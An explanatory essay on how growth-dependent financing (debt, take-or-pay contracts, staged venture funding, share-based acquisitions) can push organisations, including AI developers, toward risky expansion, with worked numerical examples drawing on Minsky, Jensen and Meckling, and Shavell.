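# Growth-dependent financing and the pressure toward risky expansion

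## What it means for an organisation to depend on growth

An organisation depends on growth when it cannot meet its obligations, or keep its funding, unless its revenue or valuation keeps rising. A company can get into this position by borrowing more than its present income will repay, by signing contracts for costs that fall due years ahead, or by selling shares at a price that makes sense only if the company becomes much larger. Critics have said that this kind of financing pushed railways, savings banks, property developers and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence into risks they would otherwise have declined. The claim is plausible, but it combines separate claims about money, motives and consequences, some of which may be true and others false.

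### Wanting growth and needing it

Most companies would like to grow, but far fewer need to. Leonhardt, Juschten and Spash (2017), in *To Grow or Not to Grow?*, interviewed owner-managers of growing and non-growing small and medium-sized firms in Austria. They found that firms pursued growth partly because it contributed to innovativeness and employee motivation. These are reasons to prefer growth, but a firm that ignored them would still pay its bills, though it might become a duller place to work.

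Janischewski, Bohnenberger, Kranke and colleagues (2026), in *Defining growth dependence*, call a factor of this kind a growth driver because it tends to stimulate growth but brings no penalty if growth does not occur. They reserve "growth dependence" for a system that cannot keep functioning adequately with little or no growth. They apply the term to labour markets, social insurance and public finance, but note that the framework also fits a firm and its revenue. They say that anyone who uses the term should specify the system, the unit in which growth is measured, the rate that counts as growth, and the function that would fail without it. Here the system is a single organisation, the unit is its revenue or valuation, and the function is paying what it owes on time. The rate differs from case to case, and finding it is a large part of the analysis.

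Janischewski and colleagues also reject a looser definition, under which a system depends on growth if it merely does worse without it. Nearly every company does worse when its sales stagnate, so that definition would cover nearly all of them.

Evidence from small firms suggests that many do not need to grow. Gebauer (2018), in *Towards Growth-Independent and Post-Growth-Oriented Entrepreneurship in the SME Sector*, cites empirical studies in which a large fraction of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) grow slowly or not at all. *How important is growth for SMEs*, an online survey of SMEs in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, drew 700 valid questionnaires, and for a third of respondents growth in size was not a strategic issue at all. The sample was not representative, so this share cannot be generalised to all firms. In the survey, a firm's attitude to growth was also associated with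 whether it had recently used external financing. This association is equally consistent with outside money creating a need to grow and with owners who already want to grow seeking outside money.

In *Fear of stagnation?* (2017), Richters and Siemoneit reviewed the mechanisms that writers had proposed as growth imperatives and concluded that neither commercial competition nor the expectation of profit is one, though some economists hold that the market compels every firm to expand. In *Growth imperatives* (2019), they placed such mechanisms on a scale between free will and coercion. If they are right, a company does not depend on growth merely because it competes in a market, and the dependence has to come from something more specific, such as how the company is financed.

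### Debt, equity and fixed costs

A company raises outside money mainly as debt or equity. If it borrows, it owes interest and repayment on agreed dates, however business goes. An investor who buys equity becomes a part-owner. The company doesn't have to repay this investor, who instead gets a share of whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Companies often repay a large debt by taking on a new one when the old one falls due. This is called rollover, and it works as long as somebody is willing to lend.

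Leverage is the share of a company's assets financed by debt. Suppose the assets are worth 100. If the company borrowed 20 and the owners put in 80, a fall of 10 in the assets' value costs the owners an eighth of their stake. If it borrowed 80 and the owners put in 20, the same fall costs them half their stake.

A company is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it has the cash to make each payment when it falls due. A firm that owns a valuable factory but has no money for Friday's wages is solvent but illiquid. A firm whose debts exceed its assets is insolvent, but it can carry on for years if it has recently raised a lot of cash. A firm's cushion is the cash or owners' capital that can absorb the shortfall from a bad year before the firm needs new money to make its payments.

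A brewery that sells fewer bottles buys less malt and glass, which are variable costs, but it pays the same rent, which is a fixed cost. A fixed commitment is a future payment that a company owes whatever its revenue. Examples include rent under a long lease, interest, and payments under take-or-pay contracts, which are common in the natural gas trade and require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. The contract gives the supplier an assured income to support building a pipeline, and the buyer can ask for a lower price in return. AI developers buy computing power on similar terms. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, must pay under its non-cancellable contracts even for capacity it does not use, while many of its own customers can stop spending at any time.

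A take-or-pay contract works much like a loan for the buyer, which must make the scheduled payments in full even when its sales are poor. But accountants usually do not count commitments to buy future supplies as debt, so a company can report low leverage while carrying heavy fixed obligations.

### Three sources of dependence

*Debts to service.* A company with debts depends on growth when its present income doesn't cover the payments due. A landlord who collects 8 a year in rent after costs and owes 5 in interest can continue for decades without growth, provided the lender keeps renewing the loan. If the landlord owed 12 instead, they would have to increase that income by half or borrow the difference. The economist Hyman Minsky classified borrowers by the size of this gap between income and payments.

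*Costs committed before the revenue arrives.* A company that needs a plant, a network or a fleet often has to order it years before the customers appear. Let R be the company's revenue in a year, v the variable cost of each unit of revenue, and F the fixed commitments that fall due in that year. The company breaks even, in the sense that the year's income covers the year's payments, if

(1 − v)R ≥ F.

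The left side is what remains of revenue after variable costs. Dividing by (1 − v) gives the revenue the company needs, R ≥ F / (1 − v). If v stays constant, the required revenue rises at the same rate as the commitments, so when the company signs its contracts, it is in effect choosing the growth rate it will need.

Take a company with v = 0.3, cash of 50 and first-year revenue of 100. Its commitments are 70, 140 and 280 over three years. It breaks even in year one, because 0.7 × 100 = 70, but its revenue must then double every year to keep it breaking even. Suppose revenue grows by 50% a year instead.

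| Year | Fixed commitments | Revenue needed to break even | Revenue at 50% growth | Left after variable costs | Cash at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 140 | 200 | 150 | 105 | 15 |
| 3 | 280 | 400 | 225 | 157.5 | −107.5 |

In year two the company is 35 short and pays the difference out of its cash, which falls to 15. In year three it is 122.5 short. Spending the remaining 15 still leaves it 107.5 short, so it cannot pay its bills despite growing 50% a year, a rate most businesses would welcome.

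Spending its whole cash cushion by the end of year three would lower the growth the company needs only from 100% a year to about 85%. To survive at 50% growth, it would have had to start with 157.5 in cash, more than its first-year revenue. Cutting costs is not a realistic alternative, because at 50% growth the company would have to reduce variable costs from 30% of revenue to about 1% from year two onwards. It therefore needs new money, easier terms from its suppliers, or faster growth.

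If commitments stay at 280 after year three, a company that has reached revenue of 400 needs no further growth, so the dependence in this example is temporary. Janischewski and colleagues advise against calling a system growth-dependent if it would work again after a painful adjustment to no growth. By that standard the example is borderline. Unlike a national pension system, though, a company that runs out of money in year three may not survive the adjustment.

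A company's share price can depend on growth because investors pay for what they expect the company to earn later. In the simplest textbook formula, a share is worth D / (r − g), where D is next year's payout, r is the return investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow for ever. With D = 1 and r = 10%, the share is worth 10 if investors expect no growth and 25 if they expect 6%. If they lower their expectation from 6% to 3%, the price drops to about 14, even if the company has lost no customers.

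Such a fall hurts shareholders, but it hurts the company only if the company needs to sell more shares. Baker, Stein and Wurgler, in *When Does the Market Matter?*, call a firm equity-dependent if it needs outside equity to pay for its next investments. They ranked firms on an index of this dependence and found that investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. A company that doesn't need outside equity can keep paying its suppliers even if its share price halves.

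Its managers may still feel the pressure. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, the economist Michael Jensen considers companies whose shares trade at no less than twice their underlying value. By definition, such a company can produce the results to justify its share price only by luck. A chief executive who tells the board that the price ought to come down can expect to be replaced. So, on Jensen's account, managers first use up the good projects, then make acquisitions and investments that only look like growth, and eventually manipulate the accounts. He guesses that Enron, the energy trading company, was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion of real value trying to defend the $40 billion excess. Nortel, a maker of telecommunications equipment, bought 19 companies between 1997 and 2001 for more than $33 billion,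 often with its own shares, and later wrote most of them off.

Jensen considers a reply from the economists Shleifer and Vishny that a company with overpriced shares can use them to buy real assets cheaply, so its original owners may come out ahead even after the price falls. Jensen answers that Nortel's owners did not, and puts their loss at $44.5 billion against a required return of 12% a year. That rebuts the argument for Nortel at most. Enron and Nortel both failed, and a collection of failures would leave out companies that grew enough to justify an extravagant share price.

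### The claim as a chain

The claim that growth dependence leads to risky expansion has five links:

1. The organisation depends on growth.
2. Growth threatens to fall short of what its obligations require.
3. The people in charge come to prefer options that they would otherwise have rejected.
4. They act on that preference, and the organisation does something different.
5. Financial risk rises, or third-party harm does, or both.

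Evidence for one step does not establish the next. A company that must double its revenue every year, and does, depends on growth but never faces a shortfall. A threatened shortfall may make managers more careful, so that they cut spending or sell a division. A board, a lender or a regulator may stop managers who would like to gamble. A changed decision can also leave everyone as safe as before. Even if each of the four steps followed from the one before it in 80% of cases, dependence would lead to the final outcome in only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

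In a survey that Jensen cites, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 chief financial officers what their companies might do if earnings looked likely to miss a target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would reduce discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and more than 55% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. This is good evidence that financial targets change decisions, or at least that finance officers say they do. But missing an earnings target is much less serious than failing to pay a creditor, so we can learn little from the answers about companies that depend on growth. We can learn still less about harm, because the question groups advertising with maintenance, and cancelling an advertising campaign endangers nobody, while postponing the inspection of a pressure vessel may endanger people who live nearby.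 The result from Baker and colleagues has a similar limit, since they measured how much firms invested and not how dangerous the investments were.

Financial risk is the chance that the organisation or its investors lose money. Third-party harm is damage to people who are not its owners, lenders or customers. Either can occur without the other, though writers on risky expansion often fail to distinguish them. A fund that bets its capital on the price of copper takes a large financial risk, but if it loses, its investors may be the only people harmed. A rich, debt-free factory can poison a river for decades without coming close to bankruptcy.

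A company's risk of default and the danger it poses to outsiders can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the company in the example cuts its variable costs from 30% to 20% of revenue from year two by dropping safety checks on what it sells. At 50% growth, it ends year three 70 short instead of 107.5. Its finances have improved a little, but the danger to outsiders has grown. A study that measured only the company's chance of default would record this as a reduction in risk.

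Legal liability makes harm to outsiders a financial risk for a company if the victims can identify the cause, sue and collect. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, names "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI models and adds that these could expose the company to product liability and damage its reputation. Even if the victims win, a company can pay damages only up to what it owns and what its insurers cover, and the victims bear the rest.

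## Financing that must be renewed

A company whose income does not cover its payments can stay in business for as long as someone else supplies the difference. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how much of this outside money they need. A hedge unit can pay both interest and principal from its own cash flow. A speculative unit can pay the interest but not the principal, so it has to roll its debts over as they fall due. A Ponzi unit cannot cover even the interest, and has to borrow or sell assets to pay it. The name recalls Charles Ponzi, who paid earlier investors with money from later ones, but a Ponzi unit can be honest. For example, a developer putting up an office block collects no rent until the building is finished, and often borrows to pay the interest in the meantime.

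The same business can pass through all three conditions. Suppose a hotel has revenue of 40 a year and fixed running costs of 27. It owes 200 at a floating interest rate and must repay 4 of the principal each year.

| Situation | Cash flow after running costs | Interest | Principal due | Surplus or shortfall | Kind of finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest at 4% | 13 | 8 | 4 | +1 | Hedge |
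| Interest at 6% | 13 | 12 | 4 | −3 | Speculative |
| Interest at 7% | 13 | 14 | 4 | −5 | Ponzi |
| Interest at 4%, revenue 37 | 10 | 8 | 4 | −2 | Speculative |
| Interest at 4%, revenue 34 | 7 | 8 | 4 | −5 | Ponzi |

A rise of three percentage points in the interest rate, or a 15% fall in revenue, turns the hotel from a sound borrower into one that borrows to pay interest. At 7% it must borrow 5, of which 4 replaces the principal it repays and 1 goes towards the interest. Its debt grows to 201, which increases next year's interest. Minsky notes that a Ponzi unit, by borrowing to pay interest, reduces the margin of safety it offers its lenders.

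At 6% interest the hotel, like the landlord who could cover the interest, needs willing lenders but doesn't need to grow. At 7%, the debt grows a little faster every year if revenue stays flat. Revenue of 41, an increase of only 2.5%, would stop the debt from growing in the first year, but the longer the hotel waits, the more revenue it needs.

### Why calm periods might breed fragile finance

Minsky also argued that over a long period of prosperity, whole economies move from mostly hedge finance towards a large share of speculative and Ponzi finance. He pictured each loan as a negotiation over expected profits between an enthusiastic businessman and a sceptical banker. When profits match forecasts for years, borrowers repay and the banker has less reason for doubt. Banks also make their money by lending, and look for new kinds of loan to sell. In his model, profits depend on investment,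 so while businesses are borrowing to invest, their profits seem to justify the borrowing.

Even a modest rise in interest rates can then do a lot of damage. If the authorities raise rates to fight inflation, speculative units become Ponzi units, as the hotel did between 6% and 7%, and the net worth of existing Ponzi units quickly disappears. Borrowers who are short of cash sell assets, and when many sell at once, prices may collapse.

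The theory is hard to test. Whether a borrower counts as hedge or Ponzi depends on the income it expects from its assets, which Minsky called its "conjectured" receipts, and outsiders cannot observe expectations. He did not say how long a protracted period of good times has to be. He also held that government intervention changes the course of the cycle, so a long boom without a crash could mean that the theory is wrong, that the intervention worked, or that the crash is still to come. Even a boom and bust that fit his theory would not rule out other explanations. AIER, an American free-market research institute, cites the economist David Prychitko's observation that Minsky's hypothesis shares many features with the theory of the Austrian school, which usually attributes booms and busts to artificially cheap credit.

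The three categories are easier to check than the theory of booms, since anyone with a company's accounts can compare its cash flow with the payments it owes. But they only show how badly the company would be hurt if lenders refused it, and don't show what its managers will do to avoid a refusal.

### Staged financing and the next round

A startup without profits resembles a Ponzi unit, except that it has no debt falling due on a fixed date. It pays its staff with money from its last sale of shares and will need to sell more before that money runs out. A startup that has $24 million and spends $2 million a month more than it earns will run out of cash in a year. If raising money takes six months, it has only the first six months to produce something that investors will pay for.

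Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, deliberately use this arrangement. Under staged financing, they pay in instalments, each depending on results or on a condition set in advance, as in some recent investments in AI developers. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending, where companies are hardest for outsiders to judge. Investors gathered information periodically and, as Gompers puts it, kept the option to discontinue funding.

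Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) illustrate the value of that option with an example in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*. A project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so it loses $1 million on average and nobody should fund it. Suppose an experiment can reveal whether the chance of success is 10% or zero, and there is a 10% chance of the good result. After a good result, investing $11 million yields an expected $100 million, a gain of $89 million. After a bad result, the investor stops. The experiment is worth 10% of $89 million, or $8.9 million, and an investor who can run it for less should do so.

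If the experiment costs $5 million, the investor expects to gain $3.9 million. This assumes that the second instalment will be available, but venture funding is volatile. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the danger that a healthy startup runs out of money because investors in general have stopped investing "financing risk". In this example, a 44% chance of this happening just as the experiment succeeds would reduce the expected gain to zero.

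A startup may also find money, but at a lower price per share than last time. Investors call this a down round. Suppose founders and staff hold 6 million shares, and earlier investors bought 4 million at $10 each. The company now needs $20 million and can get only $4 a share, so it issues 5 million new shares. The founders and staff's stake falls from 60% to 40%.

They may fall further, because earlier investors often hold preferred shares with protection against dilution. A common weighted-average formula would reset the investors' original price from $10 to $8 here. Their $40 million would then convert into 5 million shares, and founders and staff would keep 37.5%. A "full ratchet" would reset the price to $4, so the $40 million would convert into 10 million shares and founders and staff would keep under 29%. If each share carries one vote, founders and staff would then have lost control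 of the company. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes full ratchets as common in down rounds.

New investors can also ask for a larger liquidation preference, the sum they receive before ordinary shareholders get anything when the company is sold. DLA Piper's *Down Rounds 101* lists preferences above the usual one times the investment among the terms they may demand. If the new investors get twice their $20 million and the earlier ones get their $40 million back, founders and staff receive nothing from a sale at $80 million or less. They could then prefer a plan that would probably fail but might make the company worth $300 million to a safe one that would make it worth $70 million. This is a form of risk-shifting, in which the people who choose a gamble leave much of the loss to others.

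Morgan Lewis' *Staying in the Fight* (2024) adds that a down round brings bad publicity and may demoralise employees and investors. Staff who took part of their pay in options to buy shares at $10 would have to pay more than twice the market price to use them, and the best employees may leave. Later investors will see the lower price and the departures. These accounts come from lawyers who advise on such deals, and are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

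### What startups do when they fear the next round

A startup that fears it will fail to raise its next round, or have to raise it at a lower valuation, might take bigger risks to show investors that it can grow quickly, or it might save its cash. Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, sets out both arguments and finds more support for saving.

Chen's sample covers 148,880 American venture-backed startups between 2000 and 2023. To estimate how likely each was to have trouble raising money, Chen had a language model score newspaper articles for signs of such trouble, trained simpler models on the scores, and applied those models to 4.1 million articles about the startups. A correlation between these estimates and the startups' behaviour would be weak evidence that financing trouble caused the behaviour, because a badly run company both worries investors and performs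 poorly. Chen therefore used only the variation in the estimates that came from shocks to economic uncertainty, such as swings in the oil price. The analysis focused on startups that had raised money within the previous six quarters and so had cash to spend.

Among these startups, a rise of 10 percentage points in the estimated chance of funding trouble reduced patents by 8%, and the drop came mainly from breakthrough patents. Employment growth was 19.9% slower. Their chance of failing nevertheless rose by 0.55 percentage points a quarter, nearly three times the normal rate. In Chen's model, this happens because a cautious startup is less likely to reach the valuation it needs for its next round.

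The method assumes that economic uncertainty affects startups only through their worries about funding. But uncertainty might also make customers postpone orders, which would slow hiring and raise the failure rate even without those worries. Patents also measure how much a company invents, so a startup could file fewer of them and still cut corners on testing its product. Even so, the result seriously challenges the assumption that the need to raise money always makes companies bolder.

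### Why venture funds favour fast scaling

Pressure to expand quickly may come more from the way venture funds earn their returns than from fear of the next round. At one successful venture firm that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, nearly 60% of investments returned less than the firm had put in. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of twenty companies. Twelve return nothing and seven return their $5 million. For the fund to double its $100 million, the last company must return $165 million, or 33 times the investment. The fund can accept a plan that will probably ruin any one company because it owns stakes in nineteen others, whereas a founder usually has only one company.

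Norbäck, Persson and Tåg (2024) give a further reason in *Risky Business*. A venture fund typically lasts about ten years, so it must sell its successful companies, and selling them is costly. Suppose aggressive scaling gives an even chance of 100 or nothing, while safe scaling gives a certain 50. An owner who never has to sell is indifferent between them. If a sale costs 10, aggressive scaling is worth 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45 to the fund, while safe scaling is worth only 50 − 10 = 40. Aggressive scaling is worth more because the fund pays no selling cost if the company fails.

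Fund managers' pay works in a similar way, according to Norbäck and colleagues. Managers usually receive an annual fee of 2% of the capital, plus 20% of the profits once returns pass a hurdle of 8%. The model is theoretical, and the small example depends on a fixed selling cost. If the cost were 10% of the price, both plans would be worth 45. Norbäck and colleagues report that the result still holds in their full model when the cost varies.

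Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, dated the start of scaling to a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson. They argue that scaling early lowers the risk that a competitor copies the idea but raises the risk of committing to a product that too few people want. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, they used 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. The average startup began to scale after four years. Those that began within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. They were also much less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

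The estimate is relative, so if 30% of comparable startups failed, it would imply that between 36% and 42% of the early scalers did. It is also an association and may not be causal. Overconfident founders may both hire early and fail for other reasons, and a crowded market could lead a startup to scale early and then cause it to fail. An early job advertisement does not show that investors demanded growth, so the study is much better evidence on whether fast scaling is risky than on whether financing causes fast scaling.

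Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scaling improved the chance of a successful exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. The link between early scaling and failure was strongest for platform companies, which connect groups of users and are often said to need speed most. But for a fund that depends on a few large wins, the size of its best exits matters as well as the number of exits. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that startups that first received venture money in boom years between 1984 and 2004 failed more often, but that those that reached the stock market had higher valuations and more patents. Investors may therefore knowingly accept a high failure rate, whether or not the failed companies' employees and suppliers would.

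### Growth bought with shares

A company listed on the stock market can grow by using its own shares to buy other businesses. American conglomerates of the 1960s, which collected businesses in unrelated industries, became known for doing this. Suppose a company has 1 million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect rapid growth and pay 30 times earnings, so each share costs $30. The company buys a slow-growing business that also earns $1 million a year, at 10 times earnings, or $10 million. It pays by issuing 333,333 new shares.

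Total earnings are now $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen 50%, although neither business has improved. If investors take this for the growth they were expecting and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the company can make another such acquisition.

| | Earnings bought | Total earnings | Shares | Earnings per share | Price at 30 times earnings |
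|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $1m | 1.00m | $1.00 | $30.00 |
| First purchase | $1m | $2m | 1.33m | $1.50 | $45.00 |
| Second purchase | $2m | $4m | 1.78m | $2.25 | $67.50 |
| Third purchase | $4m | $8m | 2.37m | $3.38 | $101.25 |

Each purchase must be twice as large as the one before. The tenth would have to bring in $512 million of earnings, and the company is likely to run short of suitable businesses long before then. Once it stops buying, earnings per share stop growing, and investors have no reason to pay 30 times earnings.

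If investors then pay 10 times earnings, the share price falls from $101.25 to $33.75. The original shareholders still gain, since a share valued at 10 times earnings would have been worth only $10 at the start. Their gain comes mostly from the owners of the third business, who accepted shares priced at $40 million that are now worth $20 million. The four businesses are worth $80 million together, the same as they would have been separately, so no value has been lost.

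Jensen thinks the usual outcome is worse than such a transfer, because managers defend the share price with bad acquisitions and eventually false accounts, as at Nortel and Enron. He relies partly on a study of mergers by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz. Buyers' shares lost $240 billion in value in the days around acquisition announcements between 1998 and 2001, compared with $4.2 billion in the whole of the 1980s. Most of the loss came from 87 deals, in which the buyers lost on average $2.31 for every dollar they spent. They could not have lost that much on the purchases alone, so investors must also have lowered their opinion of the buyers. These buyers had paid 71.6% of the purchase price in shares, compared with 35.2% for other buyers in the same years.

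This fits Jensen's account, but he concedes that it would also fit if the buyers' earlier acquisitions had created real value. A fall in the share price can also be a correction. If investors take payment in shares as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced, the price will drop even when the purchase is a good one.

Misreporting can grow as fast as the conglomerate's purchases. Suppose a company really sells 100 a year, but investors have priced its shares for 10% annual growth. In the first year it reports 110 by booking 10 of the second year's sales early. That leaves 90 to report in the second year against a target of 121, so it must book 31 of the third year's sales early. In the third year it must book 64 early. Like a Ponzi unit, it needs a larger advance each year to cover the previous one.

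Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, cited by Jensen, compared 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 100 similar companies that did not. Chief executives in the first group held an average of $30.1 million in share options that they could exercise at a profit, compared with $2.3 million in the second. Companies under pressure from their loan terms were also more likely to issue corrections. Jensen would have preferred data on all companies, to show whether heavy share-based pay makes misreporting more likely. The options may have been worth so much partly because false accounts had raised the share price.

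### When financing need not be renewed for years

Investors can remove much of this pressure by paying in advance, but they then give up the valuable option to stop. A startup that spends $1 million a month more than it earns and raises $120 million can run for ten years before it needs anyone's approval. In the example of the $11 million project with a $5 million experiment, an investor who commits the whole $16 million at the start expects to get back $10 million, a loss of $6 million. With the right to stop, the investor would expect a gain of $3.9 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude in *Financing Risk and Innovation* that the trade-off is hardest for the most innovative ventures, because the option to stop is worth most in those ventures.

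Some investors are patient as a matter of policy. Founders Fund, an early investor in Facebook, advertised that it had never removed a founder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect investors who commit themselves to patience to choose less experimental ventures, so the startups with the boldest plans may still have to raise money one round at a time. If several large companies want a startup's technology, it can sell itself to one of them at a decent price when venture funding is no longer available.

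Chen finds that a startup's estimated risk of funding trouble falls sharply in the quarter when it raises money and returns to its earlier level within two quarters. A large round lasts for years only if spending stays well below it, and a company that has just raised a lot of money can easily take on larger fixed commitments. The online toy seller eToys listed its shares in May 1999, and on the first day the stake of its chief executive, Toby Lenk, reached $850 million. According to Jensen, Lenk told his finance chief that day that they would live to regret it. eToys then built capacity for $500 million of sales, but sales peaked at $200 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy 21 months after the listing.

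## Why owners close to failure may prefer the riskier bet

The shareholders of a company close to failure still control it, either directly or through the managers they appoint. Limited liability means that if the company goes bankrupt, their shares become worthless, but its lenders cannot claim their houses or savings. Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued in *Theory of the Firm* that this protection gives the owners of a heavily indebted company a reason to gamble. If the gamble succeeds, they repay the debt and keep the rest, and if it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss.

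Suppose a company can choose one of two projects that cost the same. The safe project pays 95 for certain. The risky one pays 150 with a probability of 0.3 and 20 otherwise, an average of 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 20 = 59. A company without debt would choose the safe project. But if the company owes 100, the safe project leaves its owners with nothing, because all 95 goes to the lenders. The risky project leaves them 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 15.

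| Debt | Owners get (safe) | Owners get (risky) | Lenders get (safe) | Lenders get (risky) | Owners prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| 60 | 35 | 27 | 60 | 32 | Safe |
| 80 | 15 | 21 | 80 | 38 | Risky |
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 95 | 44 | Risky |

If the debt D is between 20 and 95, the owners prefer the risky project when 0.3 × (150 − D) is greater than 95 − D, which is when D is above about 71. They therefore start to prefer it well before the company is insolvent. At a debt of 80, the safe project would repay the lenders in full, but the owners still expect more from the risky one.

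Jensen and Meckling calculate the owners' gain from switching to the riskier, less valuable project as the lenders' loss minus the difference in value between the projects. The risky project is worth 36 less. At a debt of 100, the lenders lose 51 from the switch, so the owners gain 15. At a debt of 60, the lenders would lose only 28, so the owners would lose 8.

They also compare shares in an indebted company to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The shareholders can "buy" the company from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away. An option becomes more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain, because its holder gains from very good results and can ignore very bad ones.

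Other obligations can have the same effect as a bank loan. Payments due under a take-or-pay contract reduce what the owners keep from a safe project, and if the company fails, the supplier may never collect them. For founders, a large liquidation preference held by investors works like D in the example.

### What lenders can do about it

Lenders can make the same calculation. Jensen and Meckling note that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. In the example, ignoring interest, a lender who is promised 71 can expect the safe project and full repayment. A lender who is promised 100 should expect the risky project and will pay only 44 for the promise. Even a promise of 150, the most the company could pay, is worth only 59. A company that needs 80 therefore cannot borrow it. The safe project would repay the loan with 15 to spare, but the owners cannot convince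 lenders that they would choose it.

If lenders are this careful, a company is most likely to reach a dangerous level of debt because something goes wrong after it borrows. Suppose it borrowed 80 when everyone expected the safe project to pay 140. The owners then stood to gain 60 from the safe project and 21 from the risky one. If the market weakens and the safe project will now pay only 95, they stand to gain 15 from it, less than the 21 they still stand to gain from the risky one. A growth-dependent company is exposed to this change because it takes on commitments to match revenue it has not yet received.

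Lenders try to protect themselves with covenants, conditions in the loan contract. A covenant may restrict dividends or further borrowing, or require the company to keep a minimum level of working capital. If the company breaches one, the lender can usually demand early repayment and use that threat to influence what the company does. Jensen and Meckling thought covenants could never protect lenders completely, because the rules would have to be so detailed that the lenders would practically be running the company. Lenders with that much power might also misuse it by forcing the company into projects so safe that its total value falls.

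### Harm to people who never lent anything

A lender who fears a gamble can refuse the loan, charge more for it or insist on covenants. A family living next to a chemical plant has no contract with the plant's owner, so it can do none of these things. The family can sue after an accident, but it can't recover more than the company has.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies that could cause more damage than they can pay for. An owner with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can never pay more than it has. This can happen even if the utility has no debts and is in no danger of failing.

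Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of an accident that would cause damage of 1,000. Precautions that take time and effort worth 5 to the owner would halve that chance. They would prevent expected damage of 1% × 1,000 = 10, so they are worth taking. But an owner whose company has assets of 200 would save only 1% × 200 = 2, and will not take them. The precautions are worthwhile for the owner only if the company has assets of more than 500.

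In Shavell's notation, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the damage. The level of care that is best for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. If a company's assets y are smaller than ℓ, an owner who cares only about average results minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

Debt makes the problem worse. A company with assets of 600 and no debt would take the precautions, because they save its owners 6. If it owed 200, its owners would have only 400 to lose, and the precautions would save them 4, which is less than they cost. A company that borrows heavily to expand can therefore have less reason to prevent accidents even if its expansion is going well.

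These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The precautions then remove the owner's whole 2% risk of having to pay, so they are worthwhile for any company with assets above 250. Shavell, whose model treats care as effort, concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. Under a negligence rule, companies also pay nothing for the harm they cause while being careful, so they may do too much of something dangerous.

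Companies can insure against liability, but a company that couldn't pay for the damage has little reason to. If the owner with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can make insurance compulsory, which makes the company count the expected harm as a cost when it decides whether to build the plant. Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't observe how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than it had when its own $200 million was at stake.

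A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may exclude some companies that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant with a very small chance of causing several million dollars of damage could have an expected damage of about $100,000. If the law required $2 million in assets, a company with less than that could not run the plant, even if it were willing to pay $100,000 for the harm it might do.

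### Why owners might still refuse the gamble

Debt can also make a company invest too little. Jensen and Meckling credit this argument to Stewart Myers, who published it in 1977, and economists now call the problem debt overhang. Suppose a company owes 100 and its existing business will bring in only 70. Its owners could spend 20 of their own money on an improvement that is certain to add 30. The improvement is worth more than it costs, but the lenders would receive all 30, so the owners refuse.

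Debt can lead owners to gamble or to invest too little, depending largely on whose money is at stake. In the earlier example, the owners are using money already in the company, and most of the loss falls on the lenders. With debt overhang, the owners have to put in new money, and most of the gain goes to the lenders. A company near failure may therefore use its existing assets in riskier ways but be unable to pay for a large expansion, even one with good odds. Overhang can also make a company more dangerous, because safety equipment that would pay for itself over ten years is a poor investment for owners who expect to lose the company in two.

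In 1986, Jensen argued that debt could prevent wasteful expansion when managers' interests conflict with shareholders'. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), the idea behind his work was that people pursue their own objectives and organisations have to manage the resulting conflicts. Suppose a mature company has 30 a year to spend but good projects for only 10. Its managers may spend the other 20 on acquisitions and new factories because they would rather run a larger company. If the company owes 18 a year in interest, only 2 is left to waste after it pays the interest and funds the good projects.

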